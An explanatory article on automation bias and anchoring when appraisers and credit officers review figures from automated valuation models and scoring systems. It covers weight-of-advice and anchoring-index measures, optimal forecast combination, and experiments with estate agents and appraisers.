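# Automation bias in expert review of algorithmic valuations, and whether a blind first estimate reduces it

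## What is an expert reviewer asked to check?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and discount evidence that contradicts it. It matters in property valuation and lending, where experts now spend part of their time reviewing figures from computer models, such as house values, credit scores and risk ratings. The reviewer compares the figure with the evidence, then accepts or changes it. Lenders want this review because a person can notice things missing from the model's data. But a reviewer who has seen the model's figure may judge the correct one to be closer to it than the evidence supports, and then the review adds less than it appears to. One proposed remedy is to have the expert record an estimate before seeing the model's.

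Suppose a buyer wants a mortgage on a three-bedroom house, and a bakery wants to borrow $250,000 to open another shop. The lender needs to know what the house would sell for and how likely the bakery is to repay its loan.

### Valuing the house by hand

An appraiser (in Britain, a valuer or surveyor) starts by describing the property's plot, floor area, room count, style and condition. Say the house has 1,800 square feet and the owner put in a new kitchen and bathrooms last year. Appraisers can disagree even about these details. Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, a paper by industry authors, cite an analysis by Eriksen and colleagues of 8,531 US properties that different appraisers had valued, on average 82 days apart. The reported floor areas differed by more than 100 square feet in a quarter of cases, and the appraisers chose the same condition rating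 on a six-point scale only 32.3% of the time.

Next the appraiser looks for comparable sales, which are recent sales of similar properties. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders and sets conditions for the appraisals that support them, asks for at least three completed sales, normally from the past 12 months and where possible from the same market area. Choosing the sales still takes judgement. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025) explains that a nine-month-old sale that needs only an adjustment for time may be better evidence than a one-month-old sale that differs from the house in several ways.

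No two houses are identical, so the appraiser adjusts each sale price to approximate what that property would have fetched had it resembled the house in question. If the comparable is worse, the price goes up; if it is better, the price comes down. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) requires amounts that reflect how buyers in that market react, and warns against applying a customary $20 per square foot where market analysis supports $100. At $100 per square foot, the invented house might produce this:

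| Comparable sale | Sale price | Adjustments | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two months ago, 1,700 sq ft | $395,000 | +$10,000 for size | $405,000 |
| B: three months ago, 1,900 sq ft, with a garage | $430,000 | −$10,000 for size, −$12,000 for the garage | $408,000 |
| C: nine months ago, 1,800 sq ft, old kitchen and bathrooms | $370,000 | +$25,000 for condition, +$7,000 for the rise in prices since | $402,000 |

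Finally, the appraiser combines the adjusted prices into one value, weighting some sales more than others. Sale A needed the least adjustment, so it might get half the weight and the others a quarter each, which gives $405,000. Fannie Mae requires the result to fall within the range of the adjusted prices, and the appraiser has to explain which sales counted most and why.

Those rules leave the appraiser a lot of discretion. An appraiser who allowed $10,000 for the kitchen and bathrooms in sale C instead of $25,000, and gave that sale 60% of the weight, would arrive at $394,800. Each step could look reasonable on paper. A number the appraiser already has in mind can therefore influence several steps, and the finished appraisal may not show which ones.

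### How a model reaches its figure

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical program that estimates a property's market value from sales and property data. Many use a hedonic method, which treats a house as a set of characteristics and puts a price on each. Others select comparable sales and adjust them automatically, and some use neural networks or other machine learning. Even in elaborate models, a few variables tend to dominate. Firms that test AVMs put the number at four or five at most, according to *Automated valuation models (AVMs)* (2022), a paper from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the main British professional body for valuers.

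The figure often comes with a confidence level, which can be converted into a forecast standard deviation, a measure of how widely the model's errors are expected to spread. The European AVM Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* gives the usual interpretation, that the true market value should lie within one forecast standard deviation of the model's figure about 68% of the time. If an AVM returns $380,000 for the house with a forecast standard deviation of 10%, that range runs from $342,000 to $418,000. The appraiser's $405,000 falls within the range, but a reviewer who sees only the $380,000 figure cannot tell that it does.

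The model is probably $25,000 lower because of the kitchen. An AVM works from recorded data, so if the renovation was never recorded, the model has priced the house as it was before. An awkward layout that the data miss can make the estimate too high. RICS gives a British example from after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, when flats that might have unsafe cladding needed a certificate for their external walls, and the datasets behind the AVMs did not contain that information. Some developers now use image recognition to assess condition, which should fill in some of what the records lack. Teikari and colleagues put the median error of modern AVMs below 5% where recent sales are plentiful, but say that accuracy deteriorates rapidly for unusual properties, thin markets and fast-changing conditions.

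Appraisers differ in the errors they make. One may mismeasure a floor or overrate a house's condition, and another may do neither. An automated valuation model (AVM), by contrast, will make much the same mistake on every house whose renovation is missing from the data. The main argument for using both is that their errors differ, so each can expose the other's. That argument weakens to the extent that appraisers move their figures towards the model's only because they have seen it.

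Firms combine AVMs and surveyors in several ways. In what the European AVM Alliance calls a surveyor-assisted AVM, a qualified surveyor validates and supplements the output. In an AVM-assisted appraisal, the surveyor turns the output into a valuation that meets the legal requirements, without visiting the property. Lenders also use AVMs to check surveyors' own valuations. The Alliance, which represents AVM providers, warns that a surveyor's changes remove the objectivity of the automated process. RICS, by contrast, asks how one professional can exercise proper care when signing off large volumes of valuations in a short time, and notes that centralised desk-based reviewers may lack local knowledge. Sign-off is still needed because, as RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) points out, an AVM figure does not comply with the institution's valuation standards unless a valuer has applied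 professional judgement to it.

### Why an inflated value is expensive

The value matters to lenders mainly because it determines the loan-to-value ratio, the loan amount divided by the value of the property that secures it. Suppose a lender will go up to 80% and a property is worth $405,000. With an accurate valuation, the lender would lend up to $324,000. If an AVM fails to account for a serious fault and returns $450,000, and the reviewer accepts that figure, the lender advances $360,000, believing the ratio to be 80% when it is really 89%. If the borrower defaults and a forced sale brings in 15% less than the true value, the lender receives about $344,000 before legal costs. This would have covered the $324,000 loan with about $20,000 to spare, but is almost $16,000 less than the $360,000 the lender advanced.

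In the United States, Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac are legally required to obtain third-party insurance for their exposure above the 80% ratio, according to Cornelissen's (2026) written testimony to Congress. An inflated value can therefore make a loan that needs insurance look like one that does not. A value that is too low also does harm, because the buyer may lose the house and the lender may lose a sound loan, but it does not leave the lender with a debt that the property cannot cover.

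### Scores, ratings and overrides

The bakery's application follows a different process. A credit score is a number that a statistical model computes from data about the borrower, such as past repayments and existing debts, to indicate the risk of default. Banks had relied on such models "for some time" to decide whom to lend to when the US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), held the workshop recorded in OCC's *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* (2006). An internal rating is the bank's own grade for the borrower or the loan, and may draw on a score, the company's accounts and a loan officer's opinion. An OCC handbook calls identifying and rating credit risk the essential first step in managing it. Ratings also affect how much capital a bank must hold, because the international rules in BIS's *IRB approach* (2023) let banks with supervisory approval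 use their own internal estimates in that calculation.

An override is a reviewer's decision to replace a model's score, rating or value. European guidance, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), recognises three points at which human judgement may enter a rating. Suppose a model gives a bakery grade 6, where 10 is the worst. The credit officer may have supplied some of the model's qualitative inputs, such as a mark for the quality of management. The officer may correct an input, such as by removing a one-off flood loss from last year's profits. Or the officer may keep the inputs and change the final grade to 5 because the bakery has just signed a supply contract with a supermarket.

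Overrides leave a record. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a Saudi supervisory text that no longer applies, told banks to identify them and track their performance separately, which would show a bank whether its reviewers improve on the model. Acceptances are harder to interpret because when the officer leaves the bakery at grade 6, the file may look the same whether the officer weighed the evidence and agreed or only glanced at the number.

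### Anchoring, automation bias and the blind first estimate

Anchoring occurs when a number seen before or during a judgement pulls the judgement towards itself. That number, the anchor, can come from a machine, but it can also be an asking price or a colleague's guess. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much credit and contrary evidence too little. It can occur without a number, as when a reviewer ignores a damp wall because the software raised no warning. Both may affect an appraiser who sees an AVM figure, and the signed value alone is not enough to distinguish them.

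Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias in aviation and task monitoring has led people both to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. They attribute this to users missing the cues that something is wrong, or regarding the system as better than their own judgement. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Effort seems the more worrying factor for valuation, because disagreeing with a model can mean finding new comparable sales and writing a justification, while agreeing takes only a signature. However, annotation is very different from pricing a house, and Bengio and colleagues note that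 the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

They also cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. A blind first estimate, which the expert records before seeing the model's output, is one way to force that kind of thinking. For the house, there are three situations to keep apart:

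- **The expert values alone.** The appraiser never sees a model figure and reports $405,000.
- **The expert values after seeing the output.** The file opens with $380,000 on the screen. The appraiser does the work and reports, say, $394,800.
- **The expert values first and then sees the output.** The appraiser records $405,000, sees $380,000, and decides whether to revise.

If the appraiser sees the model's output first, the file won't show that they would otherwise have said $405,000. A blind first estimate keeps both figures on file, so the appraiser can investigate the $25,000 gap. The appraiser should keep the estimate if the new kitchen explains the gap, but move towards the model's figure if a measuring error does. Deference here means any movement of the expert's figure towards the figure shown, whether or not it is justified. Judging whether it is justified requires some outside evidence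 of the true value.

"Blind" here means blind to the model. The appraiser may still know the contract price, which buyer and seller agreed before the appraisal, and that price can also act as an anchor. A lender that bought an AVM to save time may not welcome a rule that makes the appraiser do a full valuation anyway. Bengio and colleagues note that any measure that compels people to work without AI may sacrifice some of the benefits of AI and run against users' own incentives.

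### How common model figures are

AVM use in Britain is growing from a low base. PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026) covered 11 of the 20 largest UK residential mortgage lenders and found that they relied on an AVM in 23% of new lending to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022. The share was 43% for remortgages, where loan-to-value ratios tend to be lower, and only 3% for new lending to landlords. Lenders first exclude non-standard properties, then cap the loan-to-value ratio according to the model's confidence level. Individual lenders can be well above these averages. United Trust Bank used AVMs for about half of its valuations for bridging loans (short-term property loans), according to *UTB Bridging says half of its valuations for bridging use AVMs* (Sagar, 2026). *A New Frontier of Valuation* (Graham and Xiong, 2026) reports that use remains limited in commercial property.

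The closest American figures are for appraisal waivers, which are not quite the same thing. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance (Appraisal Waiver) Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a scheme in which the company accepts the lender's submitted value without an appraisal, after its software has drawn on a database of millions of past appraisals. Waivers accounted for 28% of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans in March 2026, down from a peak of nearly 50% in 2021, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). The institute is a professional body for appraisers and has an obvious stake in the matter, but the data come from the AEI Housing Center, a think tank's research unit. House purchases still mostly involve an appraiser: the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026) puts the share with a traditional appraisal in February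 at 77.6% for Freddie Mac and 85.7% for Fannie Mae.

These numbers show how often a model or database replaces an appraiser, not how often an appraiser reviews a model's figure, which is when automation bias could arise. The evidence for American appraisers is anecdotal. In the trade-magazine article *Artificial Intelligence*, Peck quotes practitioners who use AI throughout their work but insist that the appraiser still determines the value.

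A June 2025 poll of 250 UK estate agents is more relevant. According to Property Reporter's *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents* (2025), 78% of the agents rely on AVMs when pricing homes, while 73% do not fully trust them. Some 28% regularly change the model's figure by between £10,001 and £20,000, and 77% think the tools sometimes miss things such as recent renovations. However, the poll was run by Alto, which sells software to estate agents, according to MPA's *Don’t trust AI for home valuation, estate agents warn*. Estate agents are also not licensed valuers. They advise sellers on an asking price, and no lender depends on their signature. The two outlets report one answer differently. Property Reporter says nearly 40% of agents admit that they may over-rely on AI themselves, whereas MPA says 37% think the industry may overuse it. Agents who distrust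 a model can still be anchored by its figure. An agent who adds £15,000 to that figure may feel independent of it, yet might have priced the home £40,000 above it without seeing it first.

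## How is deference measured, and when is it a mistake?

To measure how much a model's figure has changed an estate agent's or appraiser's price, a researcher needs something to compare that price with, such as a price the same person gave earlier or the prices of people who saw a different figure.

### Weight of advice

Suppose an appraiser values a house at $390,000, then sees that an AVM puts it at $430,000, and signs off on $420,000. The appraiser has moved $30,000 out of a possible $40,000. The weight of advice is that fraction:

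weight of advice = |final − first| / |model − first| = 30,000 / 40,000 = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that the appraiser kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the model's figure. If the appraiser averages the two figures according to how precise each seems, a weight of w implies that they treat the model as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate, where precision is the inverse of the error variance (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). For example, a weight of 0.75 implies that they treat the model as three times as precise.

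The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the model's, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the model's estimate is $430,000, an appraiser who moves from $429,000 to $432,000 because of a new comparable sale gets a weight of 3. The formula also counts movement away from the model as movement towards it, so an appraiser who sees the same $430,000 and goes down from $390,000 to $380,000 gets 0.25. Keeping the signs gives −0.25, but researchers typically replace negative values with zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that this replacement biases the average upwards, though they think the effect is usually small.

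An appraiser whose first estimate agrees with the model has no reason to change it, but may still be affected by the agreement. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that people's best guesses barely changed but their confidence rose significantly when a good advisor largely agreed with their first opinion. A more confident appraiser might skip a second look at the comparable sales, and the weight of advice would not measure this.

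A final figure close to the model's isn't enough to show deference. Suppose two appraisers both see the model's estimate of $430,000 and sign off on $428,000. Without the model, one would have said $427,000 and the other $390,000. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) distinguishes the agreement percentage, or how often a decision matches the AI's advice, from the switch percentage, or how often people change an initial decision to match it. Only the switch percentage can separate cases like these, and it requires a record of each person's initial decision.

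The weight of advice can be calculated only for reviewers who make their own estimate before seeing the model's, which limits its usefulness to lenders. Most reviewers see the model's figure first. A reviewer who opens a file with $430,000 on the first page may treat that figure differently from one who has already committed to $390,000.

### How much weight people usually give

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 data sets, covering 17,296 people. Participants made a numerical estimate, saw one or more estimates from an advisor, and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 39% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice. The figure was 32% when the description of the advisor suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. So a lender that tells its appraisers that its automated valuation model is accurate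 may increase the weight they give it, whether or not the claim is true.

When the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. House values are probably closer to the uncertain kind, since nobody can look up the right answer when making the valuation. Bailey and colleagues did not analyse the expertise of the people giving the estimates, who included many students, and they found signs of publication bias that could make the true average lower. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to how a licensed appraiser uses an AVM.

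An average shift of 39% also doesn't mean that most people move 39% of the way. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments in which people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of cases. They took the average in about 20%, and may have used some other weighting in the rest. Suppose six appraisers ignore the model and four copy it. Their average weight is 0.40, the same as if all ten had moved 40% of the way, but four of the ten files contain no second opinion.

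### The anchoring index

If reviewers see the model's figure before forming a view, researchers can show different figures to different groups instead. The anchoring index is the gap between the groups' estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. Say one group of appraisers sees $360,000 for a house and another sees $440,000, and their mean estimates are $380,000 and $412,000:

anchoring index = (412,000 − 380,000) / (440,000 − 360,000) = 0.40

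An index of 0 means the number shown made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved one for one with it. Studies often use medians instead of means so that one extreme estimate cannot distort the result. If a study assigns the numbers at random and the groups are large enough, the number shown is the only plausible reason for the gap between the groups' estimates.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, also used a calibration group, which made estimates without seeing an anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. Comparison with such a group can show whether one anchor has a stronger effect than the other. If appraisers who saw no number averaged $400,000, the low anchor in the example pulled estimates 50% of the way towards itself and the high anchor only 30%.

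The index depends on which anchors the researcher picks. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, tested 549 players of a mobile forecasting game, lay people who predicted things such as flight times and share prices. The average index was 0.61. As the two anchors moved further apart, the players' predictions did too, but the effect levelled off. An index measured with anchors 10% above and below a house's value may therefore be a poor guide to how much reviewers would defer to a model that is wrong by 40%.

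The hints in the game were also true. Players predicting Tesla's share price saw its high or low from the previous Tuesday, and it was reasonable to give either some weight. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large anchoring effect overall (about 0.8 standard deviations) but evidence of a smaller effect, or none, when the anchors were random numbers. An AVM figure is far from random, so even an ideal reviewer would give it some weight and score above zero on the index.

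### Exact matches in loan files

Loan files rarely contain the reviewer's own first estimate, and lenders don't randomly assign the valuations that reviewers see. But if a file records both the valuation the reviewer saw and the one they signed, a researcher can count how often the two are identical.

House values should rarely match exactly by coincidence. If an appraiser's own estimates were spread around $400,000 with a standard deviation of 8% and rounded to the nearest $1,000, the chance of any particular figure would be about 1.2% at most. Rounding to the nearest $5,000 would raise that maximum to about 6%. If 30% of files matched, something other than coincidence would have to explain it. Matches in credit ratings are harder to interpret because two careful assessments on a ten-grade scale will often agree.

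This measure misses partial deference. The appraiser who went from $390,000 to $420,000 moved three quarters of the way but would not count as a match. An exact match also does not prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have weighed the evidence and agreed, as with the bakery's grade.

### The best weight to put on the model

Whether the appraiser was right to move depends on what the house was worth. Moving from $390,000 to $420,000 cut the error from $35,000 to $5,000 if the house was worth $425,000, but raised it from $5,000 to $35,000 if the house was worth $385,000. For decisions with a right answer, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts abandoning a correct decision for wrong advice as over-reliance, and sticking to a wrong decision despite correct advice as incorrect self-reliance. Appraisers don't know the true value when they decide, so a fairer standard is the weight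 on the algorithm's estimate that would give the smallest errors over many houses.

The usual way to find that weight goes back to work on combining forecasts by Bates and Granger in 1969, which the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes. Assume that the expert and the model are both unbiased, so that each is right on average. Call the standard deviation of the expert's errors e, that of the model's errors m, and the correlation between their errors r. If the final figure puts a weight w on the model and 1 − w on the expert, the variance of its error is:

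w²m² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)·r·e·m

The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

2wm² − 2(1 − w)e² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·e·m = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the model:

w = (e² − r·e·m) / (e² + m² − 2·r·e·m)

Suppose the expert's errors have a spread of 8% and the model's 6%. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the best weight is 64 / (64 + 36), or 0.64. The variance is then 0.64² × 36 + 0.36² × 64 = 23.04, which is a spread of 4.8%. The combined figure is more accurate than the model alone, even though the expert is the weaker of the two, because some of their errors cancel out. Less of this happens as the errors become more alike:

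| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Spread at the best weight | Spread of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 6.0% | 6.6% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the best policy is to use the model's figure and ignore the expert's. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general rule that both estimates deserve positive weight only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, here 6/8. Negative correlation would be better still, and at −0.5 the combined spread would fall to 3.4%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when errors are negatively correlated, a decision maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is.

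So deference to a better model can be right. With independent errors, the appraiser who gave the model a weight of 75% was close to the best policy, with a spread of 4.9%. The average weight of 39% from the meta-analysis would give 5.4%, which is still better than copying the model (6%) or ignoring it (8%). Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational benchmark, though it is the best weight only when the two sources are equally accurate. They see the shortfall from 50% as egocentric discounting, or giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

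In practice, a lender has to estimate the 8% and 6% spreads from past cases, and Claeskens and colleagues show that errors in the estimated weights can make the result worse than a plain average. An appraiser judging the model by feel has a similar problem. According to Bednarik and Schultze, averaging can do better than weighting when the difference in accuracy is small and the person misjudges it. The 0.64 is therefore useful mainly for showing what the right weight depends on.

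It is also an average over many houses, and sometimes the appraiser knows why the model is wrong about a particular one, as with the unrecorded kitchen. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls these "broken leg" cases. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who imagined a formula predicting that someone would go to the cinema, without accounting for the leg that person had just broken. Such cases are relatively uncommon, but the right weight on the model may be close to zero when they occur.

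### What happens to the second opinion

An appraiser and an AVM that rely on the same three sales will both be affected by any problems with those sales, so their errors may be correlated even before the appraiser sees the model's figure. Seeing it increases the correlation. The appraiser whose errors start out independent of the model's, and who then moves 64% of the way to the model's figure, signs a figure that is as accurate as it can be but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's.

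That is harmless if the lender treats the signed figure as the final answer. It becomes a problem if someone later treats the model and the appraiser as two separate sources. Averaging the signed figure with the model's again would raise the spread from 4.8% to 5.1%, because it counts the model twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake as correlation neglect, which means taking agreement between overlapping sources for independent confirmation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found it among professional radiologists, who treated an AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average their performance did not improve.

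Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss by equating a set of dependent sources to a smaller number of independent ones. By the variance formula above, two equally accurate estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.3 independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.1, so the second opinion the lender paid for adds about a tenth as much as an independent one would.

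### An accurate figure or an independent check

A lender may want a review to produce the most accurate final figure, or to catch cases where the model is badly wrong. A procedure that improves accuracy can be a poor way to catch those errors.

Suppose a house is worth $400,000, but the AVM has no data on its subsidence and values it at $480,000. The lender investigates whenever the appraiser and the model differ by more than 15% of the model's figure. An appraiser working alone values the house at $395,000, which is $85,000 or about 18% below the model's figure, so the lender investigates. If the appraiser sees the model's figure and moves 64% of the way towards it, they sign $449,400. The gap is then only about 6%, so nobody investigates and the lender lends against a value almost $50,000 too high, even though 0.64 was the weight that minimised errors on average.

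No single threshold would suit every appraiser, because some keep their own estimate, some compromise, and some copy the model's figure, which leaves no gap to detect. If they all moved exactly 64% of the way to the model's figure, the lender could lower its threshold to match.

Using the appraiser's blind estimate as the final value would preserve the independent check but make the valuation less accurate, with a spread of 8% instead of 4.8%. Independent checks also produce false alarms. With independent errors of 8% and 6%, the gap between the two figures has a spread of 10%, so the 15% rule would send about 13% of houses for investigation even if the model had made no unusual mistakes. Each investigation costs money and may delay a sale.

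A lender that measures only its reviewers' overall accuracy could miss a drop in how many of the model's errors they catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures human accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, which would reveal such a drop. For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 valuations badly wrong, reviewers who haven't seen its figures might correctly pass 81 of the 90 sound valuations and catch 7 of the 10 bad ones. Reviewers who have seen the figures might pass 84 of the sound ones and catch 4 of the bad ones. Both groups would be right 88 times out of 100, but the second would let through 6 bad valuations instead of 3.

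## Do appraisers move towards a number they have been shown?

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested for anchoring in property valuations by estate agents, appraisers and students, using asking prices, earlier valuations, loan amounts and even digits from the participants' phone numbers. None of the experiments below used a model's figure, so they measure the effect of a number without any trust or distrust of software.

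### Two houses in Tucson

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published an experiment in which dozens of estate agents each toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Plous describes the design in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. The official appraisals, which the agents did not see, were $74,900 for one house and $135,000 for the other. Each agent had 20 minutes to look around and a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the listing price, which was 11 to 12% below the appraisal, 4% below, 4% above, or 11 to 12% above.

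These were the agents' average estimates for the more expensive house:

| Listing price shown | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Lowest offer they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

The agents thought the listing price was too high whichever one they saw, but those who saw the highest price valued the house $14,550 above those who saw the lowest. These two listing prices were $30,000 apart, so the anchoring index is 0.49. The average valuation rose by $12,568 when the listing price went from $119,900 to $129,900, but by only $1,982 over the next $20,000. Some of that unevenness is probably chance, because the study spread dozens of agents over two houses and four prices. Results for the cheaper house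 were similar.

When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their top three considerations, only one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous suspects that some were reluctant to admit relying on it and that many were unaware of its effect. The question was also narrow, since a listing price can move an agent's estimate by 10% without being one of their top three considerations.

Business students did the same task. A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), a blog summary of Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives an index of 48% for the students and 41% for the agents. The agents' figure is lower than the 49% for appraised value in the table, so the small gap between the groups may depend on which estimates are used. The clearer difference is that the students conceded that the price had influenced them, while the agents took pride in ignoring it.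 A lender probably can't identify the reviewers who were swayed just by asking them.

Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found larger effects, with an index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. According to the summary by Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024), in *The Effect of Anchoring Bias on the Estimation of Asking and Transaction*, the 90 agents and 90 students saw a list price of R$310,000, R$410,000 or none for the same flat. So in both experiments, experience reduced the effect only slightly. But estate agents are not appraisers, and they work with asking prices every day.

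### Another appraiser's opinion, at home and away

An earlier valuation resembles an AVM figure more than an asking price does, because both are estimates of value. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates on Appraisal*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant tract of industrial land in an area they knew. Some of them also saw an anonymous expert's valuation of the land, which Diaz expected to influence their own valuations strongly. The difference between the groups was in the direction that anchoring predicts, but it was not statistically significant.

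Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, then tested appraisers valuing property in an area they did not know. This time the anonymous expert's opinion did influence the appraisers, compared with a control group who were equally unfamiliar with the market and saw no earlier value.

An appraiser should rely more on an earlier expert's figure in an unfamiliar market than at home. Suppose the expert's errors have a spread of 8% and are independent of the appraiser's. If the appraiser's own errors have a spread of 6% at home, the variance formula gives a best weight of 0.36 for the expert's figure. If the appraiser's spread doubles to 12% in an unfamiliar market, the best weight rises to 0.69. Some or all of the influence that Diaz and Hansz found may therefore have been sensible.

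The same habit is riskier with an AVM because appraisers are likely to be least sure of themselves where there are few recent sales, and the model is also less accurate there. If the model's spread doubled along with the appraiser's, the best weight to give the model would not change, and an appraiser who relied on it more would be making a mistake.

The contrast between the two experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an earlier value shifted appraisers by 6% in their home area and 10% elsewhere, each with a standard error of 4 percentage points, only the second result would be significant. Yet the difference between them would be 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance. A better test would randomly assign each appraiser a property in their home area or elsewhere, with or without the earlier value.

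Appraisers seem to distinguish between kinds of number. *An Analysis of Judgemental Bias in Housing Choice* (Scott, 2011) reports a 2001 follow-up by Diaz and Hansz, again in unfamiliar places. The agreed but uncompleted sale price of a comparable property was the most significant influence, followed by the agreed price of the property itself and then another expert's opinion. *Market Feedback and Valuation Judgment* (Freybote, 2012), a dissertation that reviews this literature, describes an experiment by Cypher and Hansz in which commercial appraisers showed no sign of anchoring on a property's assessed value, the figure that authorities use for tax.

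### Sale prices and pending mortgages

A known price can also change which evidence the appraiser uses. *Price‐knowledge‐induced bias* (Gallimore and Wolverton, 1997) tested appraisers in the United States and valuers in Britain. Knowing the price could bias both their final values and their choice of comparable sales, which were not always the best available. For the $405,000 house with the new kitchen, an appraiser might pass over sale A for a more expensive one that resembles the house less. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss this, because every later adjustment could still be correct. Freybote cites an earlier experiment in which Wolverton found that knowing the sale price biased the choice of comparables but knowing the listing price did not.

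In *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment*, Hansz (2004) gave American appraisers identical valuation problems but told only some of them about a pending mortgage. Those who knew about the mortgage gave significantly higher values, according to Freybote. An appraiser can infer from the loan amount what value the deal requires, though the amount is poor evidence of what the property is worth. If a lender caps loans at 80% of a property's value and the file lists a mortgage of $340,000, any valuation below $425,000 may hold up the loan. Hansz thinks experienced appraisers may, without noticing, develop a habit of responding to clients' concerns.

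The direction of the effect helps to distinguish client pressure from anchoring on a number. An anchor should pull values down as well as up, whereas a client who wants the loan to go through pushes them only up. Diaz and Hansz (2010), in *A taxonomic field investigation in to induced bias in residential real estate*, compared real appraisals with a group they expected to be unbiased. Appraisers with no incentive to overvalue gave values consistent with that group's, while those under pressure to overvalue did not. The pressure was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the cases might have contributed.

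Freybote describes a 2001 experiment in which Hansz and Diaz found a similar asymmetry. Commercial appraisers who were told that a property they had just valued had sold for more than their estimate gave higher values for an unrelated property. Those told that their first value had been too high did not lower their next one. The market was rising at the time, so Freybote repeated the test in a depressed market, with 40 certified residential appraisers from Portland, Oregon. They valued two plots of land in Georgia. After the first valuation, some received a note from the seller's broker giving a sale price 15% above or below their own estimate. Neither the higher nor the lower price had a significant effect on the second valuation.

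Each group in Portland had only ten people, though, and Freybote acknowledges that the test had little statistical power. If appraisers' values for the same plot have a spread of 8%, comparing ten people with ten others gives an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 11%, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a shift of 5%, which is $20,000 on a $400,000 house. Small experiments can therefore miss effects that would matter to a lender, and those that find a significant effect will tend to exaggerate its size.

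### Polish professionals and Swedish students

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with property professionals, reported in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*. They asked 170 people in Poland to price a flat from a short description written like a property advert. Of these, 77 were licensed valuers, and the rest included estate agents, property managers and academics.

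Five experts first valued the flat without seeing a price, at an average of PLN 217,000. The researchers then added a "proposed property price" to the description, which was PLN 139,000 for 90 respondents and PLN 295,000 for the other 80. The two groups' average estimates were PLN 195,882 and PLN 267,508, which gives an anchoring index of 0.46, or 0.40 using medians. About three quarters of those shown the lower price answered below PLN 219,000, and about three quarters of those shown the higher price answered above PLN 224,000.

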